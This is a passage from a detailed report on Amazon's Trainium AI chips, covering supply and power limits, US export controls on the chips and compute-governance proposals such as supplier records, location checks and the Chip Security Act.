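*AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate* (Chen, 2026) gives the second-quarter figure. The apparent doubling at the start of the year may partly reflect a wider definition of the chip business, since Amazon also makes chips for networking and storage. Amazon separately reported that all of AWS's AI revenue was running at over $15 billion a year in the first quarter of 2026. That total includes revenue from renting out Nvidia chips, so Trainium must have earned less, and at least a few billion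 dollars of the chip revenue came from ordinary processors like Graviton.

Jassy has also estimated that the chip business would bring in about $50 billion a year if it sold its chips to AWS and others as an independent company would. Dividing that figure by a chip price would not give a reliable count of chips, because the estimate uses a hypothetical selling price, while the reported figures count what customers pay to use the chips.

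### Chips, power and buildings

A finished Trainium also needs a powered building before it can earn anything. Installations in a given period are limited by the chips on hand and by the electricity available to run them:

installed chips = min(chips delivered, available power ÷ power per chip)

The power per chip has to include cooling, networking and the rest of the server. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle campus in Indiana, part of Project Rainier, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and the computing capacity of 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. By its conversion, that equals about 1.05 million Trainium2 chips, or about 1 kilowatt per chip.

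Power did not hold Trainium back in 2025. Amazon added more than 3.8 gigawatts in the year to October, and the 1.1 million Trainium2 chips delivered in 2025 needed less than a third of that. Amazon's other servers and its Nvidia chips used the rest, so it didn't have a large surplus. But Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues noticed that three Trainium campuses looked complete from above and were probably earning little. They put this down partly to yield problems in assembly, which left the buildings short of working servers.

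The balance may be different in 2027. If a Trainium3 and an Nvidia chip each needed 2 kilowatts in total (an invented figure), installing two million Trainium3 chips and one million Nvidia chips in a year would take 6 gigawatts, more than one and a half times what Amazon added in the year to October 2025. According to CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results*, Amazon expects to double its total capacity by the end of 2027. StatementDog reports that it was still on schedule in July 2026. A serious delay could leave finished chips in storage, and Morgan Stanley cited data-center infrastructure as one reason for lowering its Trainium3 forecast.

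Air-cooled Trainium chips have an advantage here over accelerators that need liquid cooling. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe the Project Rainier buildings as nearly identical to the air-cooled ones AWS was putting up five years earlier. Amazon can build those quickly and send air-cooled Trainium3 racks to whichever site has power first. It has fewer sites to choose from for the liquid-cooled version.

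For now, money limits Amazon less than wafer supply does. Amazon expects to spend $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly for AWS, and significantly more in 2027. Its free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) was negative $42.4 billion in the year to September. Amazon can borrow to cover a gap of that size, but it can't buy 3-nanometer wafers that TSMC has already promised to other customers.

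## Export controls along the chain

US export controls cover every generation of Trainium, although a Taiwanese company makes the chips and Amazon does not yet sell them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules. Whether a shipment needs a license depends on the chip's performance, its destination, and who will own or use it. On November 19, 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed the rules on destinations and users, so many older summaries are out of date.

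### The performance test

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. Manufacturers count that as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed on a datasheet. AWS rates Trainium3 at 2.52 petaflops with 8-bit numbers, or 2,520 trillion operations per second. Multiplying 2,520 by the bit length of 8 gives a TPP of 20,160. If a chip handles several number formats, its highest TPP counts.

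BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced the two classes of controlled accelerator. The stricter class, 3A090.a, includes any data-center chip with a TPP of at least 4,800. It also includes chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density (TPP divided by the area of the logic dies in square millimeters) of at least 5.92. Class 3A090.b covers weaker data-center chips. The speeds of the two older chips in the table come from AWS's technical documentation.

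| Chip | Speed | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium1 | 190 teraflops at 16 bits | 3,040 | 0.8 TB/s | 3A090.a or 3A090.b |
| Trainium2 | 667 teraflops at 16 bits | 10,672 | 2.9 TB/s | 3A090.a |
| Trainium3 | 2,520 teraflops at 8 bits | 20,160 | 4.9 TB/s | 3A090.a |
| Trainium4 (planned) | Ten times Trainium3 | About 100,000 to 200,000 | 24.6 TB/s | 3A090.a |

Trainium1's class depends on its die size. At a TPP of 3,040, its performance density reaches 5.92 if the die is smaller than about 513 square millimeters. A larger die would put the chip in 3A090.b. Trainium4's range is wide because Amazon may have measured the tenfold gain with either 4-bit or 8-bit numbers, but even the low end is about twenty times the 4,800 threshold.

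Another pair of limits applies to China. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the agency would refuse every license for such chips. According to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), BIS now considers applications case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips that qualify. Trainium3 also qualifies, though its TPP is only 4 percent under the limit. Trainium4 will far exceed both limits.

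The bandwidth limit is meant to catch chips that generate text quickly, but it counts only DRAM, so only the TPP limit could exclude the SRAM chip in Trainium3SR.

### How US law reaches a factory in Taiwan

BIS can regulate a chip made in Taiwan because of the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology. A chip falls under the rule if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant, is such a product. Trainium almost certainly meets both conditions, since engineers lay out advanced chips with American design software and TSMC's plants contain American machines.

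A chip designer would struggle to avoid the rule. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) describes it as "extremely challenging" to exceed the performance thresholds without US tools and software. BIS also has strong leverage over TSMC, because the company needs American machines to expand and earns much of its revenue from American customers.

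The control still applies to the chip after it leaves TSMC, so a packager, a server assembler and a later buyer abroad may each need a license to pass it on. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide scope of this rule for advanced chips in November 2026. At the same time, it formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, an unenforced scheme from January 2025 that would have required licenses for exports to nearly every country. BIS therefore still has jurisdiction over Trainium chips in places where it currently requires no license.

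### The foundry rule

In January 2025 BIS also changed what foundries and packagers have to prove. They must presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14-nanometer or finer process is a 3A090.a chip meant for data centers. The presumption doesn't apply to anyone else, including Amazon. A foundry or packager can overcome it in three ways:

- An approved or authorized designer attests that the chip's performance is below the 3A090.a thresholds.
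- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- An approved packaging company packages the chip and makes the same attestation.

For packages without HBM, the transistor limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The foundry can estimate the count by multiplying each die's area by the number of transistors the process fits into a square millimeter. At an assumed 200 million per square millimeter, 30 billion transistors would fill 150 square millimeters. Even if Trainium3's two dies measure only 600 square millimeters each, the estimate for the package would be 240 billion.

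Trainium2 and Trainium3 can't use any of these routes, because they really are 3A090.a chips. The rule matters more for Amazon's other products, such as large Graviton processors. These can exceed 30 billion transistors, so TSMC would need a statement from an approved or authorized designer to ship them as ordinary chips.

BIS published lists of approved designers and packagers with the rule.

| Company | Part in Trainium | Status on the original lists |
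|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Designs the logic | Approved designer |
| Marvell | Back-end design of Trainium2 | Approved designer |
| Alchip | Back-end design of Trainium3 | Not listed |
| TSMC | Makes and packages the chips | Approved packager |
| ASE, Amkor and Powertech | Possible alternative packagers | Approved packagers |

BIS adds companies that apply and pass its review, so Alchip may have joined the list since. The original list did include two Taiwanese chip designers, MediaTek and Realtek, which TrendForce's *U.S. Whitelist Shake-up Spurs China's Order Shift, Boosts Taiwan's OSATs* (2025) described as major beneficiaries.

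Even if Alchip isn't on the list, it can be an "authorized" designer. This status is open to companies based in Taiwan and many US-aligned countries, provided they have no parent in an arms-embargoed country and agree to provide the foundry with information for BIS. TSMC then has to vet the designer and report every quarter which 3A090.a chips it sold and how many. It doesn't have to file these reports for approved designers.

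Authorized status is temporary. Companies originally had to apply for approval by April 13, 2026 to keep it, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to December 31, 2026. An applicant keeps the status for 180 days after applying. If Alchip applied on the last day, it would have until June 29, 2027 to get approval.

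A lapse probably wouldn't stop Trainium3, because Amazon, an approved designer, writes the chip's logic and could vouch for it. It is less clear who counts as the designer of the Anita version, which Alchip lays out and orders in its own name. BIS added definitions of foundries and packagers to the regulations but didn't define a designer. In any case, TSMC doesn't currently need a license to deliver a 3A090.a chip to a Taiwanese or American company in Taiwan or the United States, unless the buyer has a parent in an arms-embargoed country or plans a prohibited use.

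Since November 2026, foundries can no longer use the two transistor-count routes in BIS's 2025 foundry rule for designers based in, or owned from, countries where 3A090.a chips need a license. These designers must now obtain approved or authorized status. 이 (2026) explains in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that BIS wants to stop Chinese-funded shell companies in Southeast Asia from ordering AI chips in pieces that each fall under the limit. The change doesn't affect Amazon, Marvell or Alchip directly, though Alchip could lose smaller customers in the affected countries.

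Amazon's place on the list may also help with server assembly. The Advanced Compute Manufacturing license exception lets private companies outside the arms-embargoed countries receive controlled chips for production. BIS restricted the exception in 2025 to chips from approved or authorized designers, and kept it in November 2026. A Taiwanese contract manufacturer could therefore probably assemble Trainium racks at a plant in Thailand or Malaysia without an individual license.

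### Why design-service firms matter to enforcement

Alchip lost a major customer to US export controls in April 2021. BIS had put Phytium, a Chinese processor designer, on the Entity List, so Phytium could no longer receive goods under US jurisdiction without a license. The Taipei Times (2021) reported that Phytium had provided 39 percent of Alchip's 2020 revenue of NT$7.08 billion. That was about NT$2.8 billion, or $97 million. Alchip stopped shipping to Phytium and warned that the loss could reduce its 2021 revenue by as much as 25 percent. Its shares fell 34 percent in four trading days.

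At that point, Alchip was still asking its American lawyers whether the regulations covered its products. To answer that, a design-service firm has to know which software and machines were used to produce a chip, not just where it is made or sold, and some of that information belongs to the foundry.

According to Lee's *How Do Taiwanese Businesses Avoid Risks amidst U.S.-China Tensions*, Alchip's shares fell sharply again that November, when BIS listed another Chinese chip company, Hunan Goke. Investors evidently thought Alchip was still exposed to China. The company has since found far larger customers in North America, so it now has much more to lose by breaking US rules than by turning away a doubtful Chinese order.

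A listing works only if the supplier knows who its customer is. In 2024 analysts took apart a Huawei AI accelerator and found compute dies made by TSMC, although US rules had cut Huawei off from TSMC's advanced production years earlier. Another company had apparently ordered them. BIS's explanation of the foundry rule describes persistent attempts to obtain chips through intermediaries and shell companies, though it doesn't mention this case. When BIS issued the rule, it also added 16 companies to the Entity List, 14 under China and two under Singapore. WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) covers both measures.

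Design-service firms often know things about an order that the foundry doesn't. Under turnkey supply, TSMC may never deal with the company that will use the chip. Contracts can also forbid a foundry to examine the design files, and BIS concedes that performance is hard to judge from those files. A design-service firm that lays out both the die and the package knows how many dies go into each package and whether the package includes HBM.

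A customer could order a die with 25 billion transistors and have another company join four of them into a package with 100 billion. Because each die looks harmless on its own, BIS counts transistors across the whole package and accepts a count only from the foundry that packages the chip or from an approved packager. A design-service firm that designed the package would notice the problem months earlier.

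The same firm profits from the order, so it has a financial reason not to look too closely. BIS tries to counter this by making TSMC vet authorized designers with a questionnaire, which covers, for example, whether a freight forwarder is the final destination and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. Trainium itself poses little of this risk, since its final customer is Amazon. The risk comes from other chips the same firms design for less familiar customers.

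### Memory and the rules of Taiwan and South Korea

BIS has controlled HBM separately since December 2024, when it issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The control covers stacks whose bandwidth exceeds 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. Each Trainium3 stack supplies about 1,225 gigabytes per second from an area of about 110 square millimeters. That is about 11 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, more than five times the limit.

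SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron need a license to send such HBM stacks to China, Macau and other arms-embargoed destinations, but not to TSMC in Taiwan, so the control doesn't slow Trainium production. After packaging, the HBM control no longer applies, because BIS treats memory joined to a processor as part of the processor. The finished Trainium falls under 3A090.a instead.

The export control on HBM may help Amazon slightly, because it keeps Chinese accelerator makers from bidding openly for the same scarce stacks. If the US government relaxed the control, Amazon would face new competition for this memory.

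Taiwan and South Korea also have their own export rules. Taiwan requires permits for exports of strategic high-tech goods and keeps its own list of restricted companies, to which it added Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC in 2025. A Taiwanese firm that supplied either one without a permit would break Taiwanese law as well as any US rule that applied. For Trainium, Taiwan's more important restriction is the one that keeps TSMC's overseas plants at least a generation behind those in Taiwan.

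South Korean law protects advanced memory technology as well as finished products. Memory makers must notify the government, and in some cases get its approval, before transferring protected DRAM know-how abroad. This could matter more for Trainium4 than for earlier generations, because SK Hynix now has TSMC make the base dies for its HBM4, and the two companies have to share some design information. Neither company has reported any delay from this.

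### Sales to China and the chip tariff

Although Trainium3 meets the performance limits for a license to export to China, Amazon would have trouble meeting the other conditions. The Federal Register text requires that the sale not divert foundry capacity from similar or more advanced chips for American users. Amazon would have difficulty showing this because it can't get enough 3-nanometer wafers for its existing customers. The exporter must also have the chips tested in the United States, and the buyer must screen remote users.

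Shipments to China and Macau also can't exceed 50 percent of the product's shipments to customers for use in the United States. Amazon installs its chips in its own data centers, which may not count as shipping them to customers. If it doesn't count, Amazon's allowance is close to zero until outside sales begin in late 2027. By then Trainium3 will be about two years old and may be less attractive to Chinese buyers.

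Chips sold this way are also subject to a 25 percent US tariff. The easier license review seems to be tied to chips that first enter the United States and are tariffed there, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The tariff gives the US government a share of sales to China, an aim President Trump announced in December 2025.

Amazon's American data centers should mostly escape the tariff, because it exempts chips imported for the US technology supply chain. SemiAnalysis estimates a Trainium3 at $20,000 to $25,000, so a 25 percent tariff would add $5,000 to $6,250 per chip, or at least $10 billion on two million chips. A narrower exemption would therefore raise Amazon's costs far more than a price increase at TSMC would.

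### Trainium abroad

Amazon needs no export license for chips that it installs in the United States. Whether it needs one abroad depends on the country. BIS sorts countries into groups, of which D:1, D:4 and D:5 cover national-security concerns, missile technology and arms embargoes, respectively. The November rule added five countries, all with AWS data centers, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted.

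| Where Amazon installs its own Trainium3 chips | License needed? |
|---|---|
| Japan and most of Europe | No |
| Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil | No, because Amazon is based in the United States, but the exporter must report the shipment |
| Group D:1 and D:4 countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | Yes |
| China and Macau | Yes |

The location of a company's headquarters can also trigger the license requirement. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply 3A090.a chips to any company that is headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, or whose parent company is, wherever it takes delivery. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026) explains that BIS created doubt about this requirement in May 2025 by announcing that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion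 Rule. BIS confirmed a year later that the requirement still applied. It added that legitimate data-center operators didn't have to stop using chips they already had, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

Until November 2026, none of this prevented a Chinese company from renting the same chips. BIS had said in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the new rule, an exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in, or owned from, an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The regulations also treat an exporter as knowing this if it is aware of a high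 probability that it is the case.

At 20,160 TPP per chip, about 595 Trainium3 chips reach the threshold. Ten of Amazon's air-cooled 64-chip units exceed it, while nine fall just short. Reaching it takes about 1,125 Trainium2 chips, or about 0.1% of the number at the largest Project Rainier campus. For Trainium4, 60 to 120 chips could be enough. A fixed TPP limit becomes stricter in practice with each generation because customers use more computing power as chips get faster.

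BIS adds together data centers that are networked to share work. AWS usually runs several linked data centers in each region, so it probably can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's computing across buildings. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. It also covers changes of use, so Amazon could need a license if it installed chips for a German customer and later rented them to a Chinese one. Operators that already provided this much computing power to such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or risk future export restrictions.

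Whoever exports or transfers the chips is responsible for obtaining any required license. For rented Trainium, that is normally Amazon or its suppliers. Cloud customers mainly have to show who they are and who owns them. BIS also reduced their burden in November by removing the AI Diffusion Rule's special control on exporting the weights of advanced AI models, which it had never enforced.

The new control applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents Trainium in Indiana. BIS may consider such customers easier to monitor when the chips are in the United States, but excluding them leaves a large gap in a rule that BIS (2026) said was meant to treat remote access like physical shipment.

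Buyers will take on more of these duties once Amazon sells chips for use outside its own cloud. A foreign owner will need to check the rules before reselling the chips, moving them to another country or renting them to Chinese companies. The exemption for American companies in the five newly listed countries will also favor renting over selling there. A Malaysian company could rent Trainium3 chips in Amazon's data centers in Malaysia without any license, but Amazon would need one to sell the company the same chips.

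## What the chokepoints let governments see and stop

Export controls determine which countries and companies can get Trainium chips. Some researchers want governments to use the chips' supply chain to find out who is building powerful AI systems and, in an emergency, to stop them. They call this compute governance, where "compute" means computing power.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, start from the three technical inputs to AI: data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, but a chip is a physical object, and one user's work on it takes capacity away from everyone else. They name four properties that make chips easier to govern than the other inputs:

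- Detectability: advanced AI needs thousands of chips and a great deal of power, so outsiders can find the sites.
- Excludability: whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it.
- Quantifiability: officials can count chips and measure their performance.
- Supply chain concentration: very few companies can carry out some of the steps.

They argue that governments could use these to see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the means to do it, and enforce rules. They are much surer of some methods than of others. They call enforcement built into the chips themselves "highly speculative," whereas export controls already exist.

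### How well Trainium fits

Large Trainium sites are easy to find. Sastry and colleagues' example of a detectable system, an AWS cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips, drew about 25 megawatts. The New Carlisle campus has about 1.1 gigawatts, more than 40 times as much. Identifying a site's contents from above is harder, because Project Rainier's buildings look almost the same as the ones AWS built for ordinary servers. Small clusters can escape notice. At 2 kilowatts per chip (an invented figure), the 595 Trainium3 chips that reach BIS's new remote-access limit would draw only 1.2 megawatts.

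Trainium is also highly excludable for now, because Amazon owns nearly every chip and customers only rent them. AWS can end a customer's access remotely.

The supply chain fits the argument best. Sastry and colleagues estimate that TSMC did about 90 percent of contract manufacturing on the most advanced processes in 2020, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest layers. TSMC both makes and packages Trainium chips. Sastry and colleagues also counted chip design as concentrated because Nvidia had more than 90 percent of the market for data-center graphics processors, but Trainium's success weakens that part of the argument.

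### Counting from suppliers' records

A government with access to the suppliers' books could count Trainium3 chips to within a few percent. Suppose one year's records show these invented quantities:

- 4.10 million good compute dies sent for packaging
- 4.00 million finished assemblies that passed their tests
- 8.40 million HBM stacks delivered

Each chip needs two assemblies, so Amazon can have received at most 2 million chips. If 98 percent of assemblies work, TSMC used 4.08 million dies and 8.16 million stacks. About 18,000 dies and 237,000 stacks should then remain in storage, and inspectors could ask to see them. If the stacks were missing, they could have been used to make up to 59,000 undisclosed chips.

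The separate records also make cheating harder. If TSMC reported good dies as scrap and packaged them secretly, it would still need HBM, so SK Hynix or Micron would have to falsify its figures too. Cheating is easier after packaging, because a finished assembly already contains its memory. If the true yield were 98 percent and TSMC reported 95 percent, about 122,000 working assemblies would be recorded as failures. That is enough for 61,000 chips, about 100 times the number that reaches BIS's remote-access limit. Inspectors would therefore need to check that assemblies reported as failures really had failed, and watch them being destroyed.

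Sastry and colleagues propose an international registry that would record every transfer of an advanced chip, perhaps using an identifier built into the silicon. They doubt that anyone could build a secret factory for unregistered "ghost chips," because advanced chips are hard to make. To catch underreporting by existing factories, they suggest instruments on the production line and checks on purchases of materials.

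TSMC's quarterly reports on chips for "authorized" designers already give the US government part of such a registry. If TSMC treats Alchip as the authorized designer of the Anita version, BIS may be receiving counts for that minority of Trainium3 chips but not for the Mariana version, which makes up the majority, because Amazon's approved status exempts its own orders. BIS could fix this by requiring the reports to cover chips for every designer.

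Outsiders have much weaker evidence. The roughly 400,000 CoWoS wafers that Nvidia has not booked for 2026 would be enough to package 11.8 million Trainium3 chips. That is a valid upper limit, but it is seven times Morgan Stanley's forecast. Subtracting the wafers that Broadcom and AMD use would lower the limit, but analysts have to estimate those too.

Epoch AI's estimate of Amazon's share of CoWoS can't narrow the range, because Epoch AI calculated it from its own estimate of how many chips Amazon received. A leaked wafer order would be independent evidence, but the number of chips per wafer is uncertain by nearly a factor of three. Even with satellite images, Epoch AI's count of Trainium2 chips was nearly 80 percent too high, so an error of up to a factor of two is realistic for estimates from public data.

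Even an exact chip count doesn't measure computing power without a performance rating for each type of chip. By BIS's measure, 2 million Trainium3 chips have 2.7 times the processing power of the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon had "landed" by February 2026, although there are only 1.4 times as many.

### Stopping production

How soon the supply of new chips ends depends on which stage stops. The table uses lags from Epoch AI and assumes that Amazon receives 2 million Trainium3 chips a year.

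| Stage that stops | Companies involved | Weeks until deliveries end | Chips delivered in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery of finished chips | TSMC, Alchip | 0 | 0 |
| Packaging | TSMC | About 8 | About 310,000 |
| HBM supply | SK Hynix and Micron | At least 8 | At least 310,000 |
| Production of compute dies | TSMC | About 16 | About 620,000 |

Amazon would keep installing chips after the last delivery. If building and installing the servers takes another month (also an invented figure), the number of installed chips would grow for about 12 weeks after packaging stopped and 20 weeks after die production stopped. Stored parts would extend these periods. For example, a three-month stockpile of HBM would add 13 weeks if only the memory makers stopped.

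Action further up the chain takes much longer to affect chip supply. If ASML stopped selling machines, TSMC could keep running the ones it has, although maintaining them would become harder. If Synopsys or Alchip stopped work, Amazon would still have its finished Trainium3 design but would lose time on later generations.

Taiwan could refuse TSMC an export permit, South Korea could restrict SK Hynix, and the Netherlands licenses ASML's exports. The United States has power over Amazon and Micron directly and over TSMC through the American technology in its plants. But US export law governs shipments to and between foreign countries, so it is poorly suited to keeping chips out of data centers in Indiana. To stop those deliveries, the US government would probably need emergency powers, import restrictions or a new law.

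An order covering only Trainium would leave Amazon free to install the two million Nvidia chips it plans to deploy over two years. To stop Amazon's total computing power from growing, a government would have to block both kinds of chip, most likely by acting on TSMC or on Amazon itself.

### Chips that Amazon keeps

Amazon never sells most Trainium chips to outside buyers, so rules that license sellers or make them report their customers could miss over a million accelerators.

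But as the cloud provider, AWS knows who pays for each account, how many of those chips it uses and for how long. An October 2023 US executive order required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Such a training run would take about 43 days on 100,000 Trainium2 chips running at 40 percent of their rated speed (an assumed efficiency), and AWS could hardly overlook a customer using that many chips for that long.

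Sastry and colleagues suggest using this position to enforce rules. A government could require a developer to submit safety audits before AWS gave it access to a large block of chips, and AWS could withdraw that access if the developer broke the conditions. This would be more precise than denying chips to an entire country. They want governments to set the conditions, because cloud companies profit from granting access.

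AWS may see only part of a developer's work, because the developer can divide it among several clouds. Anthropic, for example, also uses Google's TPUs. AWS can't tell from usage volumes what a customer's model can do, and looking inside the customer's work could expose trade secrets or personal data. Amazon also invests in Anthropic and develops its own models, such as Ergo, so a government that relied on Amazon to report dangerous projects would need it to report on its business partners and itself.

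### Sales outside AWS

Amazon took about six months to commit to selling Trainium. ServerNews' *Amazon начала переговоры о продаже своих ИИ-ускорителей Trainium сторонним ЦОД* (2026) reports that Jassy raised the idea in his April letter to shareholders and that talks with possible buyers followed. According to Chen, by the second-quarter earnings call Jassy saw a "real chance" of sales to data centers Amazon doesn't run. He confirmed the plan in October. "We intend to do so late in 2027," he said in a statement quoted in EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans to Make Trainium Available Beyond AWS in Late 2027* (2026). Amazon's announcement gave no prices, customers or specifications.

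DeSantis discussed the early talks in June at VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris. He would not name the possible buyers but pointed to growing demand outside the United States for locally run computing power. ServerNews connects this demand with calls in Europe to depend less on American technology, although DeSantis insisted the trend had not hurt AWS.

Selling Trainium chips to customers makes oversight more difficult. A European company that buys Trainium to run its own computing will probably object if Amazon, or the US government through Amazon, can still monitor its use or switch the chips off. AWS has hesitated to sell chips partly because its cloud customers also pay it for storage, security and monitoring. AWS learns much of what it knows about customers' activity from those services, so it would lose some of that knowledge with each sale.

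A sale does create records that in-house use does not, such as an invoice and a delivery address, and a sale to a foreign buyer is an export that BIS can license. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, each $1 billion of sales would cover 40,000 chips, enough for 67 clusters at BIS's remote-access limit, each potentially with a different owner.

TechSpot reports that Amazon will start by selling ready-to-use systems, which should help limit smuggling at first, because two racks full of servers are harder to move secretly than a box of chips. Amazon will also probably sell directly to the final owner. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained in an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) that chips often pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling.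 By one estimate, more than 450,000 advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025.

Trainium is also less attractive to smugglers than Nvidia's chips, because most AI developers have never written software for it. The startup Reactor needed a couple of months and help from Amazon employees to get one model running on it. This protection is shrinking because Amazon now has a tool that automatically converts programs written in PyTorch, the most popular AI framework, to run on Trainium, and AI coding agents have become good at writing instructions for the chip.

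Amazon could limit what buyers do with the chips by restricting the connections between systems. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that communicate at full speed only within an approved group. A 64-chip Trainium3 system has 9.2 terabytes of memory, enough to run a very large model, but it would be poorly suited to training one if its links to other systems were slow. Amazon has not announced such a limit, and it seems to want buyers to have flexibility, since TechSpot reports that Amazon's engineers are testing Trainium with various kinds of networking equipment.

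### Proposals and their status

Congress is close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips. The House's final version of the annual defense bill includes the Chip Security Act, which would require the checks, and two other chip bills, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported on December 8 that the House could vote that week. A day later, The Business Times (2026), in *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, expected Congress to pass the measures within days, but they were not yet law.

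The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported or moved within or between foreign countries. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals as options. If the president signs the bill in December 2026, the deadline will fall in December 2027, around the time Amazon begins outside sales.

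The act probably covers Trainium, because the version introduced in May 2025 defined covered chips by export classification, including 3A090, not by brand or seller type. If the final text keeps that definition, the requirement will apply to Trainium chips that Amazon sends to its own data centers in Japan or Europe, since moving a chip abroad counts as an export even if no one buys it. It won't apply to chips that stay in the United States, or to chips already abroad unless someone moves them.

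Location signals, or pings, use the fact that a signal can't travel faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. A chip in Shanghai would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore, about 3,800 kilometers away. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but it can seem nearer only if someone extracts its secret key and replies from another device.

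CSET's researchers compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. According to Tavenner, they concluded that only physical inspections and ping-based geolocation are currently verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. They simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. Amazon's own foreign data centers may be among the better places for inspections, since one visit can cover thousands of chips.

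The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, has said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him the company could meet them. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia has not confirmed this. Amazon has not announced whether Trainium chips can respond to location pings. Trainium3's masks already exist and Trainium4's design is probably nearly finished, so any new mechanism for either chip would most likely have to rely on firmware or inspections.

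Inspections would accomplish little if chip owners could prepare for them. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March text would allow this, because it calls for "periodic" inspections, not random ones. Rehman is not a lawyer, but the criticism is sound. The Commerce Department could address it by requiring unannounced visits or by using pings instead of inspections.

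The other two bills matter less for counting chips. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips comparable to Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. It applies to other AI chipmakers as well as Nvidia, so it would almost certainly cover Trainium4, but whether it covers Trainium3 would depend on where the law sets its threshold. The Match Act targets sales of chipmaking equipment.

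The 2023 executive order also required companies to report any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. About 40,000 Trainium3 chips would reach that threshold, and the largest Project Rainier campus, with just under a million Trainium2 chips, would exceed six times that level. The order applied to whoever possessed the computing power, so it covered custom accelerators even if they were never sold. The three chip bills deal with exports, so they would not restore the reporting requirement for American data centers.

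The order also called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers that train very large models. BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access is a narrower version of this and applies only to data centers abroad.

Researchers have made two international proposals that go further, though governments have agreed to neither. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes records that track chips and components from company to company, as well as inspectors, cameras and employee interviews inside chip factories. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that would require continuous checks on how chips in declared clusters are used. Because both proposals start at the factory or the data center, they would cover the chips Amazon uses itself as well as those it sells.

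| Proposal | Status on December 9, 2026 | Chips Amazon keeps | Chips Amazon sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks | In the House's final defense bill, not yet law | Only those it sends or moves abroad | Only those sent or moved abroad |
| Reports on large clusters | Revoked in January 2025 | Covered above the threshold | Covered above the threshold |
| Cloud customer checks | Partly in force through BIS's rule | Covered abroad for Chinese-owned users | Covered abroad for Chinese-owned users |
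| Factory inspections and chip records | Researchers' proposal | Covered | Covered |
| On-site checks of chip use | Researchers' draft treaty | Covered | Covered |

### Objections

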